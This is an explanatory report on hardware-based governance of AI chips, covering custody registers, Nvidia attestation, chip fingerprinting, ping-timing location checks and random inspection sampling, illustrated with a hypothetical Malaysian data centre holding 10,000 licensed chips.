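# Hardware Custody and Attestation of AI Compute: When Such Controls Would Be Worth Deploying

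## What custody, attestation and activation conditions mean

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is one example. Large AI systems need thousands of these chips at once, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China and some other countries. But it is hard to tell where a chip is once it has left the seller. Governments and researchers have proposed registers of who holds each chip, chips that send signed replies to a challenge, seals that show whether someone has opened a server, and chips that slow down or stop when their holder has no valid permission.

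In this field, custody means physical possession of a chip, and attestation means evidence about a device's identity and condition, usually signed with a cryptographic key stored in the device. An activation condition is a finding, stated in advance, that will lead somebody to build or switch on a control they have so far held back. Legislation is close. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which had not passed as of 4 December 2026.

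### From designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. It sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry is therefore the first to hold a physical product, a silicon wafer with many chips still joined together. A packager, which may be the foundry or a separate assembly and test firm, cuts the wafer apart and mounts each chip with its memory and connections. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro then builds the finished part into a machine with several others. A distributor may hold the server before it reaches a data centre.

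Nvidia can have a great deal of influence over a chip it does not possess. The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro in November 2026 to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysian buyers.

Possession can be split again at the end of the chain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), which describes a US rule since rescinded, notes that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the servers, run the login security and do the computing.

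Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed tracking chips along this whole route. Monitors would count the output of each advanced factory; he estimated that fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips. Wafers and cut chips would then travel under secure, verifiable transport, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, a directory would list its unique number under that owner's name, and owners would report resales and breakages. Shavit thought packaging needed particular care because packaging plants are less concentrated than foundries.

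Governments of importing countries can lack even the last entry in such a record. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked Washington for the names of those importing Nvidia chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament on 1 December 2026, according to The Straits Times article *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

### Why chips look governable

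The case for governing AI through its hardware starts from how chips differ from data and algorithms. Anyone who has a published dataset or algorithm can copy it for almost nothing, and the original stays where it was. A chip has a physical location and a fixed capacity, so one user's computation displaces another's. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, break down hardware's advantage for governance into four properties.

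- Large-scale computing is *detectable*. Frontier training takes thousands of chips in a building that can draw more than 100 megawatts and cost up to several billion dollars.
- Chips are *excludable*: whoever possesses one can keep others off it, in the crudest case by disconnecting the power or the network.
- They are *quantifiable*, since an inspector can count them and measure their performance.
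- Few firms make them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes, and ASML alone made the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

Those market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that concentration may change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. A rule limited to these chips would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

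The argument is strongest for big clusters of new chips. Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing, and some data centres may be underground or inside other industrial plants. Chips already in use are another difficulty. Shavit observed that by 2023 sellers had shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his scheme required, and that governments might be unable to locate them.

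### What the export controls are for

The US controls have narrower aims than governing AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued them in October 2022 and widened them a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the original rules as an attempt to counter China's acquisition of semiconductor and supercomputer items that could serve its military modernisation. In its October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS (2023) also aimed to degrade the capacity for human rights violations. Its latest rule, of November 2026, aims more broadly to keep certain foreign actors from "leveraging advanced computing power based on U.S. technology" against American security and foreign policy (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The controls' focus has thus moved from who gets the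 chips towards who gets the computing power. None of these aims covers a hazardous model that an approved company trains on chips it is allowed to have.

### Ten thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company obtains a US licence for 10,000 AI chips to install in a data centre it runs in Malaysia. BIS now requires a licence for such shipments to Malaysia unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

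The chips may stay in the building and do the work the company described. Someone may move all of them, or a few hundred, to a buyer in China, which is called diversion. The company may keep them in the building but rent time on them to a customer whom US rules bar from buying them. Or an approved customer may lawfully use them for something dangerous, such as training a model that is good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

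| What happens to the chips | Who holds them | What a custody check finds |
|---|---|---|
| They stay and do the licensed work | The Malaysian company | All 10,000 present |
| Someone moves some of them away | Somebody else | Chips missing, if the check covers them and nobody has fooled it |
| A barred customer rents time on them | The Malaysian company | All 10,000 present |
| An approved customer uses them lawfully for something dangerous | The Malaysian company | All 10,000 present |

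A custody check can identify the moved chips, but it gives the same result in every other row. Even a missing chip is only a reason to investigate, since the company may have sent it for repair or resold it to a permitted buyer without completing the paperwork.

This limitation has mattered most for rented chips so far. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but apparently could rent time on them in South-east Asian data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user. The new rule requires a licence once the rented capacity passes a threshold equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. If the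 chips in the example were H100s, the company could cross that threshold by renting out about one chip in thirteen, and an inventory check would still find every chip in its rack.

A company can also hold the hardware without knowing who uses it. Many data centres are colocation sites, where the operator supplies the building, power and cooling and the tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that such operators may have limited knowledge of the ultimate users. They could cut off a barred customer's power, but may be unable to tell that the customer is barred. Regulators have accordingly set separate obligations for access. Licence terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, for chips exported to China, require the recipient to screen its remote users.

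Ownership can also change without the chips moving. Guidance from BIS (2026) makes one licence requirement depend on where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Chinese takeover of the Malaysian company could therefore change the legal position of all 10,000 chips at once. A change of customers can have the same effect, since chips already installed abroad may need fresh authorisation if the use of their capacity changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

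Lawful but dangerous use is the hardest of these to detect from outside. As Shavit stresses, training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one, and the two differ at most in code and data. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to learn something about the computation itself.

### Recording, attesting and enforcing

The original aim was to learn about the computation. Shavit wanted states to be able to verify that others were complying with rules on training large models. In his design, the chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would sample chips and check that the snapshots matched the transcripts. Ten months later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, introduced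 the term "on-chip governance mechanisms". CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) put export-control enforcement first and kept international agreements as a later application, which shifted the near-term interest towards whether an unauthorised party had the chip.

The proposals since then differ in how much the chip itself has to do. *Recording* custody requires nothing of the chip. Someone keeps a record, called a chip registry, of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are supposed to be, and updates it at each transfer. Malaysia's planned disclosure rules, under which data centres would declare the US-controlled processors they import, are a modest start on a registry. Its accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in, and the Malaysian company in the example could go on declaring 10,000 chips after selling 500.

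*Attesting* custody adds evidence that the holder can't produce just by writing a statement. The prover (here the Malaysian company) must show compliance, and the verifier (here perhaps BIS) checks it. The verifier sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its device key, a secret stored in the chip. Ten thousand valid replies are much better evidence than a declaration, provided that nobody has extracted the keys, but they don't show who is renting the machines.

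*Enforcing* a rule through the chip avoids waiting for someone to act on the evidence. CNAS sketches a security module that would block a chip from running without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require it, a current operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. Diverted chips would then stop working when their licences lapsed. Lawfully held chips would also stop working if the licensing office made a mistake, so enforcement needs to be more reliable than either of the other kinds.

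Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty mechanisms along similar lines, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. His monitoring category is wider than a custody record because it includes power consumption, billing data and customer identity, which bear on access and use. He also observes that export controls rely on somebody being able to verify a chip's end use after the sale, but provide no means of doing so. This gap explains much of the interest in such mechanisms.

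The more ambitious controls still need the simpler ones. A verifier who receives 9,500 valid replies learns that something is wrong only if a register shows that there should be 10,000, and CNAS accepts that on-chip mechanisms would need to be backed by ownership tracking and some physical inspection. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list verifying chip location and enforcing limits on computing use as unsolved problems. They also warn that hardware monitoring could be used to surveil people doing legitimate work.

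### Researching, building and switching on

"Deploying" a hardware control can mean at least three decisions, and people who appear to disagree about it are sometimes talking about different ones.

*Researching* a control means designing it, making prototypes and paying people to try to break them, without committing anyone to using the result. *Building* it means putting it into chips that customers will buy, including the great majority who will never divert any. This usually covers only chips made from then on, although CNAS suggests that an early form of operating licence could arrive as a firmware update, without new hardware. *Switching it on* means that a government or manufacturer starts to rely on it, for example by demanding the signed replies or letting a licence lapse.

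Both of the main policy papers on the subject rely on the distinction between these steps. CNAS wants the security features built in early but says they "need not be used immediately". O'Gara and colleagues say technical research should create tools that developers and governments can later choose whether to use. They add that this research cannot be purely reactive, because hardware changes take so long to reach commercial production. One can fully accept their argument for research and still think that nobody should put a dormant off-switch into every AI chip, because it would also be available to later governments and to anyone who learned to trigger it.

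An activation condition governs the decisions to build a control and to switch it on. It does not govern research, which is partly how people find out whether any control is worth activating. A useful condition names the finding that triggers it, the body that makes the finding, the control it applies to and the decision that follows. A hypothetical condition for the Malaysian site might be that if auditors find more than 100 of the 10,000 chips missing, and the company cannot account for them within 60 days, BIS will require signed location replies from every chip licensed for the country. That is a condition for switching on, and it is useless if the chips cannot produce such replies. The condition for building that capability would have to be one that could be met years earlier, on less evidence.

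The finding also has to be about something the control can affect. Proof that barred companies were renting time across half of Malaysia's data centres would be alarming, but it would not justify switching on a location check, because the check would report every chip in its licensed location.

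## How a chip proves its identity and its state

The H100s in the Malaysian example can already sign replies to a challenge, if the company has put them in suitable servers. Nvidia built that ability for confidential computing, a commercial service that protects a customer's data and models on machines that somebody else runs. For example, a hospital that rents AI chips may worry that the cloud provider's administrators could read patient records while the chips process them. Confidential computing runs the hospital's work in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware seals off from the provider's own software. Before sending any records, the hospital wants evidence that this environment is genuine, and remote attestation is the process that supplies it over a network. Governance proposals use the same process to check on whoever holds the machine.

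### From the factory to the checked reply

Nvidia has published only outlines of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details for the H100 by reading Nvidia's patents and intercepting messages between the chip and its software.

The factory burns a unique, secret device key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can rewrite the key, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it. The chip signs with this private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. If every H100 shared a key, a valid signature would show only that some H100 had replied, and a single leak would let people imitate all of them.

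A verifier also has to know that the key belongs to an Nvidia chip. Otherwise the company could generate a key on a laptop and pass the laptop off as an H100. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the public half of the key to a genuine device. The H100 has a chain of five certificates, from the key that signs its replies up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, since compromised software on the server might supply a false one. It then checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. Without that check, the verifier would still accept a key that Nvidia knew was stolen.

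When the chip starts up, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The chip also measures the firmware by computing a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The H100 combines these measurements with its fused secret to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its replies. The device key signs the attestation key's certificate, which links the two keys. Without the measurements, a chip could still prove its identity, but one running old firmware with a known security hole would give the same reply as an updated one.

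The verifier now sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number it has never used before. A developer's outline of the procedure on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, lists generating the nonce as the first step. The chip signs the nonce as part of its reply, so a reply made earlier will not match. Without a fresh challenge, the Malaysian company could record 10,000 valid replies on the day the chips arrived, sell 500 of the chips to a buyer in China and send BIS the recordings for years.

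The H100 replies with a report of 64 records, each holding the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware. The report also identifies the firmware and driver versions. The chip signs the report with its attestation key so that the holder's server, which passes the report on, can't replace a bad hash with a good one undetected.

Finally, the verifier compares the hashes with known good values, which Nvidia publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests. Without these values, the verifier could not tell whether the hashes belonged to approved firmware. According to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, anyone can query them through a public service. The values must also be authentic. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists checks that the certificates behind them are still valid, and that the response about whether those certificates have been revoked is not a replay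 of an earlier one.

### What a valid reply proves

If one of the Malaysian chips passes every check, BIS knows that something holding that chip's key signed a reply after BIS sent the challenge, and that the firmware values in the reply match those Nvidia published. If nobody has copied the key, the chip itself signed the reply.

The reply gives no evidence of where the chip is, a limit that *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out in Nvidia's system. A server in Malaysia could forward the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, which would answer it. Checking location requires another measurement, such as how quickly the reply arrives. The reply also doesn't show who controls the chip, because the key identifies only the chip itself and stays the same when tenants or owners change.

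Establishing what the chip is computing is even harder, although confidential computing provides some evidence about software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a remote party checks the AI chip's report together with a signed measurement from the server's main processor. That measurement covers the software loaded into the protected environment, so a company could use it to show that it had launched a particular program. An inspector would still need to know what the program does and which data it uses for training.

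Confidential computing can even make oversight harder, because it hides a tenant's work from the data centre's operator. Nvidia presents this as a benefit to the tenant, but its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also accepts that operators cannot assume a tenant's work is benign. An operator that wanted to help BIS identify a barred customer's training run would see less of that run with confidential computing switched on.

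A valid reply also goes out of date. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which suits a customer who wants reassurance before sending data. BIS would have to repeat the challenge, because a reply in January does not show that the company still has the chip in June.

The whole process depends on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, publishes the good values and confirms whether certificates have been revoked. Intel describes two independent verifiers for a server that combines the two firms' products, but only Nvidia's checks the AI chip. Running these services also gives Nvidia some information about who has which chips, because it collects IP addresses and each device's unique identity, according to its privacy notice. However, an IP address is weak evidence of location, because the chip's holder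 can route a request through another country.

A matching hash shows that the firmware is Nvidia's, but the firmware can still have flaws. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 and its driver did not encrypt some of the data that controls how they exchange commands. Someone who controls the server might therefore be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia, but much of the system remains closed to outside researchers. BIS may be content to rely on Nvidia, an American company, but a verifier in Beijing would have more reason to object.

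### Which Nvidia chips support it

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, so the many older chips still in use do not have it. Blackwell added encryption of traffic between chips, and Rubin raised the number of chips that can work together inside one protected environment from eight to 72. In the table, the Hopper and Blackwell limits come from Nertney and Mandakolathur, and the Rubin figures come from Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

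| Generation | Examples | AI chips in one protected environment | Traffic between the AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | One, or all eight in certain servers | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Up to eight | Encrypted |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 main processors | Within the protected environment |

Hopper chips are about as useful as Rubin chips for an inventory check, which needs only one reply per chip. The group sizes matter more for evidence about a large computation, which may run on thousands of chips at once.

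Even when a chip supports the protected mode, a particular server may not be able to run it. Hopper and Blackwell chips need a main processor from Intel or AMD with matching security features, and the operator has to turn the mode on. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but it did not support the eight-chip mode, so they tested one chip at a time. Systems that pair Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own Grace processor have also lacked support. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing services, says Nvidia announced support for existing Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026, in a form called Confidential Bare Metal. Customers who use it have to build and secure the operating system and all other software themselves.

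The protected mode also reduces performance somewhat. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed. When it tested a large language model on B300 chips, output fell by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on how many requests the chips were handling and how long they were. The test covered only running a finished model. Requiring the Malaysian company to keep the mode on could therefore reduce its output by the equivalent of several hundred chips out of 10,000, at the upper end of Nvidia's range.

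### When the holder is the adversary

The designers of confidential computing assume that the cloud provider's administrators, or an intruder, may control all the ordinary software on the server. They also guard against what Nertney and Mandakolathur call basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to a connector to record the data passing through it. But Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues do the same because they consider attacks on the inside of the chip difficult and quite likely to destroy it.

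A hospital that rents from a reputable cloud provider can reasonably stop here. An outsider would have to get past the provider's guards, and the provider would lose customers if they learned that it was breaking open chips to read their data. In governance, the party under suspicion holds the chips and employs the guards. The Malaysian company could work on its chips undisturbed for years, and it could afford to ruin dozens of them if that let it sell hundreds more.

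People with physical access to trusted hardware can extract keys from it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes how an adversary could then move the real chip and leave a decoy in its place that responds with the stolen key. The decoy would pass every cryptographic check. Nvidia could revoke the chip's certificate, but only after someone found out.

Attestation still offers some protection because each chip has its own key. A company that wanted to sell 500 chips unnoticed would have to extract 500 keys, whereas with a paper registry it would only have to leave a number unchanged. How much protection attestation gives depends on how the cost of extracting a key compares with the price of a smuggled chip.

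The holder can also fail to answer. Confidential computing does not guarantee that a machine will stay available, and Nvidia's white paper also puts denial of service out of scope. This matters little to the hospital, which can withhold its records and find another provider if it gets no valid reply. BIS has no records to withhold, and it could not tell from the silence whether a chip had broken down, was offline for maintenance or was running in China. To give the holder a reason to answer, BIS would need something else, such as the power to refuse the company's next export licence or a chip that stops working without a signed permission.

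### Identifying a chip without a stored key

If people can steal a chip's stored key, an alternative is to identify the chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design, which software can measure. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could tell otherwise identical devices apart by small differences in speed inside their graphics processors. Tee and Happel propose using such differences, which they call fingerprints, to check AI chips.

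In this design, a trusted tester runs a measuring program on each chip before its sale. The program takes a starting number, called a seed, and gives a different result for each combination of seed and chip. The tester runs it with many seeds and records the results. After the sale, the verifier sends one of those seeds, the chip runs the program again, and the verifier compares the new result with the recorded ones. The verifier uses each seed only once, like a nonce, so the holder cannot reuse an old answer. The possible seeds must also be too numerous and too unpredictable for the holder to compute every answer before moving the chip.

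A chip such as the H200 contains many processing units that work in parallel. The program runs threads on these units that race to add one to a shared counter, over and over. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies slightly from chip to chip. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They treated eight of every ten runs as the pre-sale record and the other two as later checks. For each check, the closest match among the recorded runs came from the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right chip every time.

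These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 is a small number of chips. If the 98.8% rate held for the Malaysian site, each round of checks would misidentify about 120 of the 10,000 chips, more than the 100 missing chips that triggered the hypothetical activation condition. Even for the paired method, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 98.5%, which would mean 150 errors. The task would also be harder at that scale, because the number of pairs to tell apart rises from 276 to nearly 50 million. Tee and Happel expect that a larger fleet would need more measurements of each chip, both before sale and at each check.

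Measuring enough seeds in the factory for a daily check over five years would take almost 12 hours per chip, with eight runs per seed as in the experiment. Measuring enough for a weekly check would take less than two hours. Nobody measured the chips now in use this way before they were sold, so their trusted record would have to start in the holder's own building.

Researchers have also yet to establish whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use, according to Tee and Happel. If the fingerprints drift, honest holders will fail the check.

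The biggest uncertainty is whether a holder could cheat. The method fails if someone can simulate a chip well enough to produce its answer without having the chip. It also fails as a check on location if someone can make the program run faster than the verifier expects. A holder who cut 1% from the 2.9 seconds would gain 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel to a point more than 4,000 km away and back. Tee and Happel suggest having many measuring programs, so that a holder who had defeated all the known ones could still be caught by a new one. But the tester would have to run every program on the chip before sale and keep some of them secret.

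A fingerprint also identifies only the chip, not the firmware it is running, so a verifier who cared about the firmware would still need the signed measurements. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes a related method that identifies a chip by the timing of its memory. The method needs no key from the manufacturer, and even an ordinary tenant on a consumer Nvidia card could use it.

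### Attesting a whole data centre

Neither a key nor a fingerprint can show that somebody has opened a server and taken its contents. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to every important component in the data centre and linking the results with tamper-evident security cameras and logs of who has been let in. Outside parties, such as regulators, could then check this evidence themselves. Main processors, AI chips and network chips can each attest to their own state, but Aarne describes the present arrangement as a patchwork. The proposal comes from a short talk by Aarne, who works on compute policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

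At the Malaysian site, inspectors could check the chips' replies against the camera footage and door logs. If 500 chips stopped replying, inspectors could see whether anyone had opened those racks and who had been in the room. If all 10,000 chips replied but the cameras showed people wheeling out servers, inspectors would have reason to suspect decoys. To cheat undetected, a company would have to extract the keys and also make the footage and door logs match the chips' replies.

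Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's network adapters and one of its switches, the devices that join separate chips into a cluster. Aarne also hopes that developers could prove facts about the work itself, such as that a model was running with particular safeguards or had a certain architecture, without revealing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Aarne expects commercial demand to fund some of this, since customers want the same assurances as regulators.

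The talk describes a direction for research and gives no test results. Aarne says that much of the technology lacks standards, and that governments cannot require it or make agreements about it until someone specifies exactly what it must do. Even with standards, attestation would cover only the devices that reply, so it would miss a second room full of undeclared chips. Inspectors would have to find that room some other way, for example by comparing the site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need.

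## How the location and number of chips are checked

A valid signed reply shows BIS that a chip's key is in use, but not where. The verifier can estimate roughly where the reply came from by timing it, since a very fast reply must have come from nearby. This is called ping-based location verification, after the ping, a short message that one computer sends another to measure how long the answer takes. It works only for chips that reply, so to account for the others, BIS would need a register of the chips that should be present and in-person inspections.

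### From a delay to a distance

Suppose that BIS, or someone it trusts, runs a server in Singapore. The server sends a fresh random number to a chip at the Malaysian site and starts its own clock, which it stops when the signed reply arrives. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond (ms), a thousandth of a second. The signal has to travel there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds gives

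maximum distance = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km.

Some links are faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that the chip could be up to 150t km away, where t is the round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 8 ms, the chip is within 800 km by fibre and within 1,200 km by any link. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is just under 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in mainland China. A reply that takes 30 ms allows 3,000 km by fibre, which is far enough to include Hainan and Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore. But the chip could also be just across the strait in Johor on a slow connection. A reply in under about 13 ms therefore rules out China whatever the link. A reply between 13 and 20 ms rules it out only if the signal went by ordinary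 fibre, and above 20 ms the verifier learns nothing useful about whether the chip is in China.

A holder can easily delay a chip's reply, but each extra millisecond only widens the area in which the chip might be. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would need a faster reply, which the speed of light prevents. A signal from Singapore takes at least 17 ms to reach Shenzhen and return, or 26 ms through fibre. The chip can't reply early, because it must first receive the number it has to sign.

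Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that people can route pings through proxy networks or disable them. Proxies can defeat checks that rely on an internet address, but not those that require a timed, signed reply. A proxy in Singapore would have to forward the number to a chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would add to the measured reply time. Hoefer is right that people can disable pings, and missing replies are a harder problem than proxies.

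The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. As with fingerprints, a holder can exploit this by speeding up the work. Every 10 ms saved can hide another 1,000 km of distance, so signing needs to be fast, or at least take a very consistent amount of time.

### Several servers and a rough answer

Congestion slows internet traffic unpredictably, so a verifier would ping each chip many times and keep the fastest reply. If one of 100 replies takes 8 ms and the rest take 40 ms, the chip must be close enough for an 8 ms round trip, because congestion can't make a distant chip look close.

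Extra servers help when the connection to one of them takes a roundabout route. If a chip never replies to the Singapore server in less than 30 ms but replies to one in Jakarta in 15 ms, it is within 1,500 km of Jakarta if the signal travels by fibre, and within 2,250 km whatever the link. That rules out Hainan, which is more than 2,700 km from Jakarta. The chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for every server, so the closest server is often enough to rule out a location. A second server also gives some protection if somebody breaks into the first.

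El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET found that even in the best conditions, a system that times pings could hardly locate a chip to better than about 20 km. Over fibre, 20 km adds only 0.2 ms to the round trip. Johor Bahru is about that far from central Singapore, so a ping might not show which side of the border a chip was on, though it could still rule out China.

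*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Aarne works, lists several unresolved issues with finding a chip anywhere in the world, which it calls the general problem. Showing only that a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier, and IAPS thinks a feature that does this is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

Estimating where a chip is also takes more guesswork than showing that it is outside China. For an estimate, the verifier has to convert reply time to distance using a typical internet speed, which is well below the speed of light in fibre. IAPS warns that a holder could make a chip seem closer than it is by using dark fibre, meaning spare cable that carries no other traffic. For example, a verifier who assumed 120 km per millisecond would take a 20 ms round trip to mean the chip was at most 1,200 km away,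 when a chip on dark fibre could be 2,000 km away. A verifier who only wants to exclude China can assume the speed of light in fibre instead, so dark fibre doesn't help the holder. More honest sites will then give inconclusive replies, so the verifier needs more servers, closer to the chips.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing. IAPS puts the accuracy of GPS at between 3 and 100 metres in most cases, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing. But the chip has to work out its own position from outside signals, which a holder can fake with equipment that costs about $200. The signals may also fail to reach the inside of a data centre. Locating chips by nearby phone masts or wifi has similar weaknesses and would probably mean adding an antenna.

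### Silence and stolen keys

El Español notes that a chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet cannot report its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) finds that timing gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing. This gap matters because a crate is easier to divert than a running server. The first ping can come weeks after the chips leave the factory, and a chip diverted on the way may never respond to one.

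Chips that haven't been smuggled also miss checks. If 1% of the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips were down for maintenance on a given day, 100 would miss that day's check, so an alarm on every missed reply would be useless. BIS could instead ask only about chips that hadn't replied for, say, 30 days. That list would be much shorter, but a smuggler would have a month before BIS asked about the missing chips.

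Timing also does not protect against the decoys with stolen keys that Tee and Happel describe. If a small computer in Johor, Malaysia, used a stolen key to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, timing its replies from more servers would not help, because the replies really would come from Johor.

### Keeping a register

BIS could compare the register with the replies to identify any chip that had not responded, and then ask the company about it.

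A similar check already exists for mobile phones. Every phone has a unique number, which it transmits when it joins a network, and the network can refuse a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. This works because a phone is of little use without a network, but an AI chip can keep computing even if its owner never connects it to a register.

Keeping the register up to date depends mostly on reporting duties. CNAS (2025) proposes that BIS use its existing authority to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership of controlled AI chips. Under such a rule, the Malaysian company would have to report a resale, and the buyer's report should match. If only one of them reported, BIS would have a discrepancy to investigate. But colluding firms can file matching reports, and either can get a chip removed from the register by reporting it broken, since there would be no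 buyer's report to contradict the claim.

Records of past pings can add to the register. IAPS suggests storing a baseline delay for each chip and investigating sudden changes. Such a change does not prove that the chip has moved, because a new network route could also cause it. El Español describes Lucid Computing's work on signed certificates that record where a device was at a given time. These would give auditors, as well as the verifier, a history of the device's location.

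### How many chips an inspector has to check

A register of chips is unverified until someone compares it with the chips in the building. Inspectors can do this without checking all 10,000 chips if they choose entries at random from the register and ask to see those particular chips.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 chips are missing. Each random check has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that 150 checks all do is about 0.98^150, or 5%. That leaves about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

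If only 20 chips are missing, 150 checks would find a gap just 26% of the time. With 1,400 checks, each missing chip has an 86% chance of not being sampled, so the chance that none of the 20 is sampled is 0.86^20, again about 5%.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 200 | 150 |
| 100 | 300 |
| 20 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

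As long as the sample is a small part of the site, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share and hardly depends on the site's size. A site with 100,000 chips and 2% missing also needs about 150 checks, so inspection takes less work per chip at larger sites. If each check took five minutes, 150 would take one inspector about 12 hours and 1,400 would take nearly three working weeks.

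Inspectors have to spread their checks around the building. H100s commonly sit eight to a server, so the company has about 1,250 servers, and a thief would probably take whole servers. Suppose an inspector, to save time, checked all 152 chips in 19 servers. If the thief had taken the 200 missing chips in 25 servers, the inspector would have only about a 32% chance of picking any of those servers.

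Since a single gap may have an innocent cause, it should lead to a larger count.

### Surprise visits and seals

These figures assume that the company can't prepare. If it knows that inspectors come every January, it can rent out 500 chips in China from February and bring them back before the next inspection. If it knows which racks they will look at, it can keep those full. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample after they arrive.

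Random inspection dates remove the first opportunity. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of coming in any month, a company with chips missing for six months would face an 82% chance of at least one visit. Inspectors would make an average of three visits a year, and each could be short. If 20 chips stayed missing, ten visits of 150 checks, each with a fresh sample, would detect the gap about 95% of the time, roughly as often as one visit of 1,400 checks.

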